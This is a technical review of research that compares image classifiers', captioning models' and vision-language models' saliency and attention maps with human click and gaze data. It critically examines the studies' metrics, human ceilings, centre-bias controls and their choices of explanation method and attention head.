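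Linsley and colleagues argue that playing with a network did not distort the ClickMe maps, because they correlated strongly with maps of the same photographs from Clicktionary, where both players were people. The correlation is reassuring, but two sets of maps can agree on an animal's head and still differ in ways that matter when comparing classifiers. Players also had limited success in getting the network to recognise the object, which it failed to do in time in 47% of rounds. The researchers kept the maps from those rounds too. The 84-network study provides better evidence, because it found a similar pattern with the Clicktionary maps.

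Linsley and colleagues also tested whether the marked regions help people. They briefly showed 120 participants 80 photographs, half of animals, with only part of each visible. Participants had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each photograph contained an animal. One group saw the regions that ClickMe ranked highest, and the other saw those that SALICON ranked highest. The ClickMe group reached its best accuracy with about 6% of the pixels visible, while the SALICON group needed the full image. The ClickMe regions are therefore sufficient for this task, but telling animals from other things is much easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and players mostly marked animals' faces, which are probably particularly useful for recognizing animals.

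### 84 networks compared with the ClickMe maps

Fel and colleagues tested 84 networks that other researchers had trained. Most were convolutional networks, but the set also included vision transformers, networks trained without labels, and networks trained to resist small changes to the image. They used input gradients to explain every network because the method works the same way on all of them and has no settings to choose. For each ImageNet validation photograph with ClickMe data, they computed the rank correlation between the gradient map and the average human map.

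They then divided the result by a human ceiling of 0.66, the average correlation between the maps of two random halves of the players:

$$\text{match} = \frac{\text{mean rank correlation with the human maps}}{0.66}$$

DenseNet121, a convolutional network, had the best match, at 38%. The most accurate network, ConvNeXt, classified 85.8% of photographs correctly, but its match was only 22%. Before the division, the two correlations were about 0.25 and 0.15.

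The ceiling is somewhat low, which raises the networks' scores, because an average over all players is more reliable than an average over half of them. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if two halves correlate at $r$, the full average has a reliability of $2r/(1+r)$, which is 0.80 here. A perfect prediction could then correlate with that average at about $\sqrt{0.80}$, or 0.89. By this stricter standard, DenseNet121's match is about 28% and ConvNeXt's about 16%. The order of the networks stays the same because every score is divided by the same number.

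To control for centre bias, Fel and colleagues averaged the ClickMe maps into a single map and scored it against the individual maps. Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than this averaged map. For the other half, a fixed map that ignores the photograph predicted what people marked at least as well as the network's own gradients did. Fel and colleagues attribute the averaged map's success to where objects tend to be in ImageNet photographs. Part of the difference between two networks' scores could therefore come from how central their gradient maps are.

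The evidence for a trade-off is a plot of match against accuracy, on which Fel and colleagues marked the frontier of networks that no other network beats on both measures. Such a frontier slopes downward by definition, even if accuracy and match are unrelated, so its slope isn't evidence of a trade-off. The low match scores of the most accurate networks are better evidence. But match doesn't decline steadily as accuracy rises, because BagNet33, which is only 63% accurate, also has a match of 22%. Fel and colleagues' claim is about what happened as accuracy rose beyond DenseNet121's.

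The pattern remained when they shrank the maps by a factor of 4 or 16, so fine-grained noise in the gradients cannot fully explain it. It also appeared with the Clicktionary maps, although these cover only 200 ImageNet photographs.

### Recognising animals in half a second

Two observers can mark the same region and still use it differently, so Fel and colleagues ran a timed experiment like the one for ClickMe, this time with networks as well as people. They turned the 200 Clicktionary photographs grey, showed between 1% and 100% of the pixels that players had marked, and hid the rest behind scrambled noise. Each of 199 participants saw only one version of any photograph and had 550 milliseconds (650 according to the appendix) to decide whether it showed an animal. A network's answer counted as "animal" if its top category was an animal.

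This gives a curve for each observer, showing how accuracy rises as more of the marked region becomes visible. The researchers rescaled the curves, because people under time pressure don't reach 100% even on intact photographs, and measured how closely each network's curve followed the human one. They again found a trade-off between ImageNet accuracy and similarity to the human curve, which BagNet33 matched most closely.

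This experiment changes the image and records the effect on the answer, so unlike a comparison of maps, it doesn't depend on any explanation method. But networks trained on ordinary photographs may do badly on grey fragments surrounded by noise for reasons unrelated to which features they normally use. BagNet33 may do better when most of the picture is missing because it classifies an image by adding up evidence from small patches.

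Results on the three tests are also less correlated than their similar plots suggest. Among networks not trained on human maps, match on ClickMe correlated at 0.77 with match on Clicktionary and at 0.51 with similarity on the timed test. The correlation between Clicktionary and the timed test was only 0.21 and not statistically significant, even though the Clicktionary maps determined what was shown in the timed test. A network whose gradient map resembles the regions people marked doesn't necessarily use those regions as people do.

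### The harmonizer

Fel and colleagues then tried to raise accuracy and match together with a training method they call the neural harmonizer. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\|\,z\big(\mathcal{P}_i(g)\big)^{+} - z\big(\mathcal{P}_i(\phi)\big)^{+}\Big\|_2 \;+\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{CCE}} \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

The first term, which is new, compares the network's gradient map $g$ with the human map $\phi$. $\mathcal{P}_i$ is level $i$ of a Gaussian pyramid, a stack of increasingly blurred and shrunken copies of a map. Players' mouse strokes aren't accurate to the pixel, so the comparison includes coarser levels, where the two maps can match if they mark roughly the same area.

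At each level, $z$ rescales a map to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so the overall size of the gradients doesn't matter. The superscript $+$ then sets negative values to zero. For example, a map with the values 4, 2, 1 and 1 becomes 1.63, 0, 0 and 0. Only regions of above-average importance remain, so the network isn't penalized for how it ranks the background.

The second term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CCE}}$, is the usual cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network gives the correct category a high probability. The third term discourages large weights $\theta_j$, which is a common way to guard against overfitting. $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ control how much the first and third terms count. Fel and colleagues trained on all of ImageNet's training photographs and left out the first term for photographs without a ClickMe map.

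The match of a vision transformer rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy by 4 percentage points. VGG16 and ResNet50 improved in similar ways, while a fourth network, EfficientNetB0, matched people much better but was barely more accurate. The researchers measured the match on validation photographs, so the networks had not just memorised the human maps. (Linsley and colleagues had already improved both measures in 2018 by training a network's attention module on ClickMe maps.)

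The result shows that a model can be highly accurate and have gradient maps that resemble human attention maps. It is less certain that the transformer now recognises objects more as people do, because the training directly optimises the quantity that the score measures. However, the harmonized transformer's curve in the timed test also moved close to the human one, which suggests a real change because the loss didn't optimise for this. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis, describes the method's aim as making networks "right for the right reasons".

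### Other explanation methods

In an appendix to the 84-network study, Fel and colleagues compared the vision transformer's attention rollout with the ClickMe maps, before and after harmonization. The correlation was 0.393 for the ordinary transformer and 0.38 for the harmonized one, which complicates the study's main finding. They conclude that the harmonizer changes how the transformer integrates information into a decision, not how it allocates attention.

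With gradients, the ordinary transformer's match was 28.7%, well below the 38% of DenseNet121, the best of all 84 networks. With rollout, it scores 0.393. That is a match of about 60% if the figure is a plain correlation, or 39.3% if Fel and colleagues had already divided it by the ceiling, and both are above DenseNet121's match. Rollout isn't necessarily more accurate than gradients, but if the choice of explanation method can change a network's position this much, the trend across networks could depend on it too.

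The Clicktionary study had already found that the choice of saliency method can greatly change how well a network's maps match human ones. Linsley and colleagues applied several methods to one network, VGG16. Maps from layer-wise relevance propagation had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the human maps, while those from a sensitivity analysis had a correlation of 0.03. Class activation mapping scored 0.10 and 0.06 in the two experiments, even though the researchers had picked the version that matched the human maps best. The gap of 0.30 between the first two methods is nearly three times the gap between DenseNet121 and ConvNeXt.

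The original ClickMe study used activity in a middle layer, rather than gradients, to measure how well networks match people, and its three networks show no trade-off between accuracy and match. Linsley and colleagues trained them on the ClickMe photographs without the human maps. A plain ResNet-50 reached 36% accuracy and a 44% match. Adding one kind of attention module gave 34% accuracy and a 64% match, and adding another gave 46% accuracy and a 64% match. The most and least accurate networks therefore matched people equally well. The comparison covers only three networks, and their accuracy is low because they had much less training data than usual.

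Input gradients may also depend on how smoothly a network's score changes with its input, not just on which regions matter. In the thesis, Fel links human-like explanations to robustness, particularly in networks designed so that their output can never change faster than their input. If a network's score fluctuates with tiny changes to the image, those fluctuations can dominate the gradient map even when the network relies on the dog's face. Some of the differences among the 84 networks could therefore come from smoothness.

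Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of all 84 networks with rollout, relevance propagation or occlusion, so the trade-off with accuracy has only been shown for gradient maps. Occlusion would be a good method to try, because it works the same way for every network design and measures the effect of hiding a whole region.

### Gaze on birds, X-rays and faces

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola et al., 2026) used eye tracking instead of clicks to compare a convolutional network (ResNet50), a vision transformer and Vision Mamba. Like the transformer, Vision Mamba cuts the image into patches, but it reads them in sequence and keeps a running summary instead of exchanging information between every pair of patches.

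The gaze came from three earlier datasets. In the first, 25 people compared photographs of two similar birds and then had three seconds to classify another. In the second, one radiologist read 1,083 chest X-rays. In the third, 20 people looked at faces with no task. The researchers trained the transformer twice, once adjusting all of its weights and once keeping nearly all of them frozen at their values from earlier training on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy, followed by the Pearson correlation with gaze:

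| Network and explanation method | Birds | X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, Grad-CAM | 84.5%, 0.74 | 78.5%, 0.15 | 96.3%, 0.68 |
| Transformer, relevance propagation | 87.6%, 0.60 | 81.3%, 0.16 | 97.9%, 0.46 |
| Frozen transformer, relevance propagation | 83.7%, 0.57 | 73.8%, −0.04 | 70.2%, 0.28 |
| Vision Mamba, relevance propagation | 84.3%, 0.13 | 63.6%, −0.01 | 97.2%, −0.11 |

On birds and faces, the transformer is more accurate than ResNet50 and matches gaze less, which fits the trade-off. But each design has its own explanation method, and changing the method can change the result. For example, replacing Grad-CAM with a variant called Score-CAM raised ResNet50's correlation on X-rays from 0.15 to 0.35. Stefani and colleagues also describe a medical study in which transformers were more accurate, but experts found the convolutional networks' Grad-CAM maps more consistent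 with human perception. Alqutayfi and colleagues, who ran that study, concluded that Grad-CAM doesn't suit transformers. The most accurate recent classifiers often have new designs, so an explanation method that suits older designs better could produce a trade-off by itself.

The two transformers make a more direct comparison because they share a design and an explanation method. The fully trained one is more accurate and, by Pearson correlation, matches gaze better on all three tasks. An earlier study of driving by Hwu and colleagues had a similar result. According to Stefani and colleagues, it found that VGG16's maps were closer to gaze when the network was highly specialised for its task.

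However, Stefani and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion for X-rays, where they say that freezing the weights improves interpretability at a cost in accuracy. They rely on another score, Jensen–Shannon similarity. It rescales the model's map $P$ and the human map $Q$ to sum to 1 and compares each with their average, $M=(P+Q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSS} = 1-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

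On X-rays, the frozen transformer scores 0.65 by this measure and the fully trained one scores 0.48. Vision Mamba scores highest, at 0.82, but its Pearson correlation is about zero. Stefani and colleagues interpret this combination to mean that the map highlights the right regions but with the wrong intensities.

A nearly uniform map would also produce high similarity with no correlation. Suppose a radiologist's gaze puts three-quarters of its weight evenly on one half of an image and a quarter evenly on the other. A uniform map then has a Jensen–Shannon similarity of 0.95, although it contains no information about where the radiologist looked. Gaze on a chest X-ray covers a lot of the image, so high similarity with no correlation is weak evidence of a match. Scoring a uniform map and a centre blob on the same X-rays would show how much of the 0.82 a map can reach without using the image's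 content. The data come from a single radiologist, so they can't provide a human ceiling.

### Comparisons that need no explanation method

Hard-attention models avoid the problem of choosing an explanation method. Such a model receives fine detail only through a short series of small glimpses, whose locations it chooses, so the record of its glimpses shows exactly where it got its detailed information. Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *EVA*, compared these records with the gaze of people viewing the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a classification dataset with ten categories. They claim that optimising for accuracy can impose an "alignment tax", making a model's sequence of glimpses less like a person's.

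Their own results support this only for some changes of design. Three older models come in two versions, with glimpses at one scale or two. In all three, the two-scale version is less accurate and closer to human gaze. Pan and colleagues also took apart their own model, EVA. A version with only its convolutional feature extractor was 70.0% accurate and scored −0.023 for similarity to gaze, while a version without the extractor was 62.4% accurate and scored 0.057. (The similarity score subtracts what a model would get by always looking at the centre.)

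But the complete EVA was the most accurate of the nine glimpse-based models in the main comparison, at 79.8%, and had the second-highest similarity, 0.064. A variant of EVA that was 76.1% accurate had the highest similarity, 0.080. Across the nine models, accuracy and similarity have a weak positive rank correlation of about 0.23. All the similarity scores are close to zero. Even Gazeformer, a program trained to reproduce human gaze, scored only 0.068, so it is hard to tell which differences between the models are meaningful.

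Researchers can also compare models with people without saliency maps, by looking at the mistakes each makes. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (2025) cites a study that found vision transformers to be both more accurate than convolutional networks and more consistent with people in their errors. This doesn't contradict the ClickMe result, since a network could make human-like errors while using different parts of the image than people do. But it means that whether more accurate models are less like people depends on what one compares.

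### Shortcuts, or cues that people ignore

If the trade-off is real and the best classifiers do rely on regions that people leave unmarked, those regions could contain shortcuts, meaning regularities that hold in one collection of photographs but not elsewhere, like the dogs that Yang and Kim pasted into bamboo forests. Or they could contain valid cues that people don't use or don't think to mark. Fel and colleagues write that recent networks may have become better than people at ImageNet, but consider it equally likely that the networks exploit shortcuts, since many of ImageNet's labels are wrong. Accuracy on ImageNet can't show which explanation is right, because the test photographs share the regularities of the training photographs.

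The harmonizer offers some indirect evidence that high accuracy doesn't depend on shortcuts in the background. The harmonized transformer's maps contain much less of the background, yet its accuracy on ImageNet went up. If those shortcuts were essential, it should have gone down. The size of the gain is uncertain because part of it may come from the training recipe. Fel and colleagues checked that their recipe without the human maps reproduced the published accuracy of ResNet50 and VGG16, but they don't report this check for the transformer.

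The human maps can also leave out valid cues because the players had an easier task. In Clicktionary, the expected answer for a photograph of a border collie was "dog". ImageNet has separate categories for border collies, foxhounds, huskies and miniature poodles, so a classifier has to tell breeds apart, possibly by the coat or build rather than the face. A network that got better at this could match the Clicktionary maps less without using any shortcut. ClickMe reduces this problem because players saw the ImageNet category, but if the face alone got "husky" into the network's top five, they had no reason to mark what separates a husky from similar dogs. The bird data are a better test because the viewers had to tell similar species apart.

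The faces show a different way for gaze maps to miss a valid cue. People looked mostly at the nose and around the eyes, while ResNet50's maps were strongest around the mouth and cheeks. The mouth is a legitimate cue for recognising a happy face rather than a shortcut. Stefani and colleagues suggest that people fixate the centre of a face because they can take in the rest from there. If so, they were using the mouth too, but the gaze map doesn't show it. The viewers also weren't asked to judge the expression, whereas the network had to.

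*A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether the regions people look at are the best ones for classification. The researchers used DINO, a vision transformer that learns from unlabelled images. Earlier studies had found that its attention maps resemble human gaze considerably, although UNISAL, a program trained to predict gaze, matches it better. The researchers revealed an image to a classifier one small square at a time, up to ten, in the order given by DINO's attention or by UNISAL's predictions.

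The classifier was about 5 percentage points more accurate with DINO's choices than with UNISAL's at every step. UNISAL's squares overlapped more and so revealed less of the image, which could explain some of the difference. But DINO's choices also led to higher accuracy when the researchers showed a different classifier, ResNet-50, a single square covering 2.1% of the image, so that the area was equal. Since UNISAL was the more human-like guide, Dallain and colleagues conclude that being human-like isn't necessarily an advantage for this task.

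This supports the idea that some informative regions attract little human gaze, but UNISAL predicts where people look when they watch videos, and people trying to name an object might look at more useful places. Also, DINO and ResNet-50 both learned from ImageNet, so a region that helps both could still contain an ImageNet shortcut. Repeating the test on photographs of the same objects in unusual surroundings would help distinguish valid cues from shortcuts, because only squares with valid cues should keep their advantage there.

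## Captioning and vision-language models compared with human gaze

Many captioning models compute new attention weights over the image for every word of a caption. Researchers can average these weights into one map per photograph and compare it with the gaze of people describing the same photograph.

In *Human Attention in Image Captioning* (2019), an early comparison, He, Tavakoli and colleagues recorded the eye movements of five people while they described 1,000 photographs aloud. The participants looked at 96% of the objects they mentioned, but mentioned only 44% of the objects they looked at. A gaze map therefore includes many objects that the caption omits, and even a captioning model whose attention followed its own words exactly would not fully match it. The captioning models tested differed from people in both where their attention fell and when it moved.

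### Two encoders crossed with two decoders

Captioning models usually differ in both design and training data, so it is hard to tell why one matches human attention better than another. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues removed the difference in data by training four models on the same data. Each model has an encoder, which turns the image into a 14 by 14 grid of features, and a decoder, which writes the caption. The encoder is either a convolutional network (CNN) or a vision transformer. The decoder is either a transformer or an LSTM, an older kind of network that keeps a running summary of the text so far.

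The researchers tested the models on 200 photographs that each contained at least one person. In the Describe task, 22 participants described the scene while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. In the Social task, 27 others picked someone in the photograph and said what that person was paying attention to. The models learned the Describe task from about 414,000 captions and the Social task from 3,299.

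The score is the rank correlation between a model's map and one participant's gaze map, averaged over participants and images. The human ceiling is the average correlation between two participants doing the same task, which was only 0.272 for Social and 0.248 for Describe. The table gives each model's score as a percentage of that ceiling. The third column shows how many of the 196 grid cells the attention effectively covers, and the last column gives the rank correlation between the Social and Describe maps of the same photograph.

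| Encoder and decoder | Match, Social | Match, Describe | Cells covered | Similarity between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, LSTM | 88.8% | 89.0% | about 195 | 0.745 |
| Vision transformer, LSTM | 81.3% | 82.5% | about 195 | 0.767 |
| CNN, transformer | 73.8% | 60.3% | 91–118 | 0.344 |
| Vision transformer, transformer | 56.6% | 46.8% | 121–148 | 0.349 |
| People | 100% | 100% | 18 (Social), 26 (Describe) | 0.658 |

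The LSTM models matched people better than the transformer models did, with either encoder and on both tasks. The choice of decoder explained 43% of the variation in participants' average scores, compared with 9% for the encoder. The LSTM models also did better on all five other metrics that Christian and colleagues tried. However, the transformer decoders are larger and have four layers instead of one, so the difference could be due to size or depth rather than the type of decoder.

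The percentages look high mainly because the ceiling, the agreement between noisy human maps, is low. The best model's 89% corresponds to correlations of just 0.243 for Social and 0.222 for Describe. As with ClickMe, a perfect prediction could exceed this ceiling. If two people's maps correlate at $r$, a perfect prediction would correlate with one person's map at about $\sqrt{r}$, which is 0.52 for Social and 0.50 for Describe. Measured against $\sqrt{r}$, the best model reaches about 47% and 45%, and the worst about 30% and 24%.

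### Close matches from nearly uniform maps

The models that matched gaze best had maps that looked least like gaze. People concentrated on a small part of the image, while the LSTM models spread their attention over practically all of it. Christian and colleagues measured this spread with normalised entropy. If $p_i$ is the share of attention on cell $i$,

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 196}\sum_{i=1}^{196} p_i \ln p_i$$

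$H$ is 0 when one cell has all the attention and 1 when every cell has the same share, and $196^H$ is the effective number of cells covered. The LSTM models had an $H$ of about 0.999. At that value, a typical cell's weight differs from the average by about 10%.

Rank correlation ignores the size of the weights, so a map whose weights differ by a tenth can score as well as one that puts nearly all its weight on a single face. But when the weights are nearly equal, the decoder receives something close to a plain average of the whole image, and the small differences that produced the high score may hardly affect the caption. One could test this by setting all the weights equal and checking whether the captions change, much as Chen and colleagues did with random weights in a VQA model. The maps are also averages over all the words of a caption, so an LSTM's attention could be sharper for individual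 words than its map suggests.

Smoothness explains some of the LSTM models' advantage. When the researchers blurred each model's maps by the amount that suited it best, every score rose and the models' ranking stayed the same. With the CNN encoder, the gap between the two decoders shrank from 15 to 7 percentage points on the Social task and from 29 to 18 on the Describe task. With the vision transformer encoder, the gap grew slightly.

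The LSTM models also seemed to adapt less to the task. Their Social and Describe maps correlated at about 0.75, compared with 0.658 for people. Christian and colleagues conclude that the LSTM models are better at predicting where people look, while the transformers are more like people in how sharply they focus and in changing with the task.

The part about changing with the task is doubtful. At about 0.35, the transformers' maps changed much more than people's did, and the LSTM models were actually closer to the human figure. The human figure is also somewhat too low, because it compares the average gaze of two groups of people, and each average still contains some noise. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averages over 27 and 22 people have reliabilities of about 0.91 and 0.88 here. Correcting for this gives a similarity of

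$$\frac{0.658}{\sqrt{0.91\times 0.88}} \approx 0.74$$

which is almost the same as for the LSTM models. This is a rough correction, since it uses averages over all the photographs, but it removes most of the evidence that the LSTM models adapt less than people do.

### Centre, faces and people

Some very simple maps matched gaze as well as the trained models did. Christian and colleagues scored a centre map (the average gaze on the other 199 photographs), outlines of all the people, and blobs on all the faces. They also scored GBVS, a program that marks areas that stand out visually, and two much larger vision-language models, Molmo and Qwen3.5. To control for centre bias, they computed partial correlations that account for the centre map and adjusted the human ceiling the same way.

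| Map | Social | Social, centre removed | Describe | Describe, centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, LSTM | 89% | 68% | 89% | 54% |
| Vision transformer, LSTM | 81% | 66% | 83% | 63% |
| CNN, transformer | 74% | 54% | 61% | 48% |
| Vision transformer, transformer | 57% | 52% | 48% | 36% |
| Centre map | 74% | −2% | 94% | −3% |
| Outlines of people | 98% | 92% | 80% | 72% |
| Blobs on faces | 87% | 67% | 79% | 54% |
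| GBVS | 76% | 20% | 92% | 21% |
| Molmo | 86% | 78% | 94% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 | 76% | 54% | 66% | 32% |

On the Describe task, the centre map beat all four trained models without using the photograph. On the Social task, marking every person also beat them. An 89% match is therefore weak evidence that a model directs its attention as people do. All four models still matched gaze better than chance once the centre was removed, so their maps contain some information about the particular photograph. The LSTM models also stayed ahead, although with the CNN encoder the difference on the Describe task was no longer statistically significant.

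With the centre removed, Molmo was clearly ahead of Christian and colleagues' best model, by 10 points on the Social task and 35 on the Describe task. Before this control, as Christian and colleagues point out, their model scored about as well as Molmo with about 63 million parameters to Molmo's 7 billion. Some of Molmo's lead may come from marking edges and fine detail, which also attract human gaze. Its maps resembled edge maps more than any other model's did, and a program that marks unusual texture reached 72% on the Describe task after the same control.

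The ranking of the models also depends on which human data they are compared with. The researchers used the same attention maps to predict the brain activity of eight people who had viewed photographs in a scanner while keeping their eyes on the centre. This time the CNN encoder gave better predictions, and the choice of decoder made no difference overall. But with the CNN encoder, the transformer decoder predicted brain activity better than the LSTM did, which is the reverse of the result for gaze.

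### Choosing the attention head that fits people best

An LSTM decoder of this kind has one set of attention weights, but a transformer computes many sets in parallel, called heads. Christian and colleagues trained two transformer decoders with 32 heads each, and they also examined 784 heads in Molmo and 128 in Qwen3.5. For each of these models, they reported the score of the head that best matched human gaze.

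To check that the best head's score was not due to chance, they chose the head on four-fifths of the photographs, scored it on the rest, and repeated this until every photograph had been used for testing. For both trained transformers, the same head was best every time. Choosing and scoring on the same photographs would have raised the correlations by at most 0.003. Choosing the best head also favoured the transformers, so it can't explain why the LSTM models did better.

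Even on new photographs, the best head's score shows only that a model has at least one head whose attention resembles human gaze. In a model with 784 heads, the other 783 may attend to something else. The best head's score also tends to rise with the number of heads. If the heads' true scores followed a normal distribution, the best of 32 would on average be about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 128 about 2.6, and the best of 784 about 3.2. Molmo therefore had an advantage over Qwen3.5 unrelated to how human-like a typical head is. Reporting the scores of all the heads would avoid this problem.

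An earlier result from He and colleagues has the same weakness. They report that a convolutional network's features account for about 78% of the regions people attended to while describing a photograph, counting a region if any one of 512 feature maps was strongly active there. With so many maps, some matches would occur by chance, so the figure needs a baseline, such as the share of regions the same maps would cover if the gaze came from a different photograph.

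Other comparisons involve similar choices. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, the researcher picked the layers that best matched gaze on 54 photographs and then used them for 4,887 others. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) used CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, to predict which object people look at while listening to a sentence, such as a cake after they hear the verb "eat". The predictions depend on the version of CLIP and on how the researchers normalise and combine its maps.

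An attention head that resembles human gaze may also contribute little to the model's answers. The best evidence comes from text models. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models sequences such as AAABAAA to complete, and compared the models' attention with the gaze of people solving the same puzzles with icons. One group of heads, which mostly attended to the symbol that occurred only once, correlated positively with gaze in every model (0.373 on average). Removing the 800 heads that best fitted this pattern lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50%.

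In this task at least, the human-like heads mattered less than randomly chosen ones. The result may not carry over to images, and removing a head can have little effect because other heads do the same job. Pinier and colleagues also found that some of the heads that mattered most attended to the same symbols, so where a head attends doesn't show whether the model depends on it.

Researchers can instead select heads by what they do in the model. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, showed the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B comic strips with six panels and asked about each panel in turn. They scored each head by

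$$\text{gaze score} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}A_{k,k}$$

where $A_{k,k}$ is the attention that the head gives to panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$. They then forced the 100 highest-scoring heads, out of 1,152, to attend to a panel of their choice. The model's answer described that panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 14.6% when they did the same to other heads. Despite the name, they never compared "gaze heads" with human gaze. But the experiment shows that these heads' attention affects what the model writes, which a correlation with gaze cannot do.

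The results also depend on how the heads are chosen. Gandikota and Bau compared their rule with two earlier ones, one based on how much attention a head gives the image and the other on how narrowly it focuses. The three rules' top 100s had only 13 heads in common, and the heads chosen by the earlier rules redirected the answers less reliably. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) combines both properties to choose heads, again without human data. Redirecting gaze heads worked much less well in LLaVA and hardly at all in Bunny, two models whose image encoders stayed fixed during training.

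Even attention heads that control which region a model describes perform only one step of the process. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) identified 32 heads that read the chosen region, 23 of which were among the top 100 heads that Gandikota and Bau had published. That list contained only 4 of the 16 heads that relay information and none of the 16 that determine the language of the answer. A map of what the model attends to while describing a region therefore leaves out much of how it produces the description.

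### Maps that a model writes on request

For some models, researchers have no access to the attention weights and ask the model for a map instead. Wang and Vallejo (2026) did this with GPT-4o in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*. Ten students wore eye-tracking glasses while viewing 33 pictures of streets, corridors and other places, some of which contained hazards. The researchers asked GPT-4o to predict where people would look and to return 20 to 25 weighted points. They drew these points as discs and blurred them into a heatmap, so the map is based on the model's answer rather than its internals.

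GPT-4o's maps had an average Pearson correlation of 0.515 with human gaze, an NSS of 0.99 and an AUC-Judd of 0.806. Gemini Pro did better on all three measures and Claude did worse. Wang and Vallejo did not score a centre blob on the same pictures or measure a human ceiling. GPT-4o's NSS and AUC-Judd are only slightly above those of a centre blob on MIT300, although MIT300 used different pictures and counted fixations differently.

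The prompt also supplied part of the answer by telling the model to give high weights to faces, people, vehicles, hazards and text, and to favour the centre slightly. Wang and Vallejo suggest that GPT-4o has partly learned the human tendency to notice threats, but a model that follows this prompt will mark hazards whether or not it has that tendency. A better test would leave hazards out of the prompt and use two versions of each scene, one with the hazard and one without.

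*Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* compares the attention weights of Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 with maps made by prompting the same models for the places they would look. The prompts covered two tasks: searching for an object, such as a bottle, and memorising the scene. The table gives the Pearson correlations with the gaze of people doing the same task. The memorising scores come from the photographs that contained the object.

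| Task | Qwen, requested | Qwen, weights | Gemma, requested | Gemma, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, object present | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Search, object absent | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Memorising the scene | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.13 |

The requested maps matched human gaze better than the weights did in every case, even though the researcher had chosen the layers for their fit to gaze. For Gemma on the memorising task, the requested map scored more than three times as high as the weights. A low score for one kind of map is therefore weak evidence that the other would also score low.

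A map that a model produces on request shows what it can say about where to look, which may differ from what it used to reach its answer. When the object was absent, Qwen often stated this in its written reasoning before listing places where the object might have been. People doing the same search had to inspect such places before they could answer. During search, the order of Qwen's points matched the order of people's fixations hardly better than a random order did.

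Still, the requested maps changed with the task much as people's gaze did. For each photograph, the researcher subtracted the memorising map from the search map, once for the model and once for people, and correlated the two differences. The average correlation was 0.53 for Qwen and 0.49 for Gemma when the object was present, and 0.31 and 0.25 when it was absent. This correlation is more informative than the similarity between tasks that Christian and colleagues used, because a model's map could change as much as people's but in the wrong places.

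### The right region and the wrong answer

A model can also attend to the right region and still answer wrongly. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, tested this with questions about text in photographs, such as the words on a sign. The answer key was a box around the text that contained the answer, not gaze. Because some image regions receive high attention whatever the question, they divided the attention $A$ for a question $q$ about image $x$ by the attention for a general request $q'$ to describe the image:

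$$A_{\text{rel}}(x,q) = \frac{A(x,q)}{A(x,q')}$$

They then compared the total attention inside the box with the average for other boxes of the same size. In all four models, the correct box received more attention than average in most layers. The margin was similar whether the model answered correctly or not. They averaged over all the heads in each layer, so this result doesn't depend on picking a favourable head.

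These models' attention matches the human attention maps about equally well whether their answers are right or wrong. In the AiR-D study, by contrast, people who answered wrongly had looked less at the relevant objects.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models find the text but can't make out its details. When they added an enlarged crop of the correct box, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the smallest text rose from 39% to 70%, and GPT-4o's rose from 66% to 76%. The crop also shows the model where to look, so the gain could have come partly from help in finding the text. But accuracy also improved when they chose the crop using the model's own attention or gradients. This supports their explanation, because the model then had no outside help in finding the text.

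Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found the same pattern in models from four families (LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL) but interpret it differently. The models' deeper layers attended much more to the regions people had marked as evidence than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. The researchers argue that the models perceive the evidence but fail to use it, partly because the models rely too much on what usually appears in text.

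High attention to a word on a sign doesn't prove that the model has read it, so the attention maps fit both explanations. The effect of highlighting is better evidence. When Liu and colleagues highlighted the regions that the deeper layers attended to and gave the model the altered image, its answers became more accurate. Highlighting adds no detail, so in at least some cases the model must have had enough information to answer but not used it. They chose these layers by how well their attention matched human boxes on a small set of examples, but the choice can also be tested by whether highlighting improves the answers.

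*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) provides further evidence that models can have visual information without using it. It tested models on pictures of familiar things with a detail changed, such as an animal with three legs. Qwen2.5-VL attended to the changed part but tended to answer from memory. The researchers also recovered the correct information from the output of the models' image encoders, which is stronger evidence than attention that the information was available.

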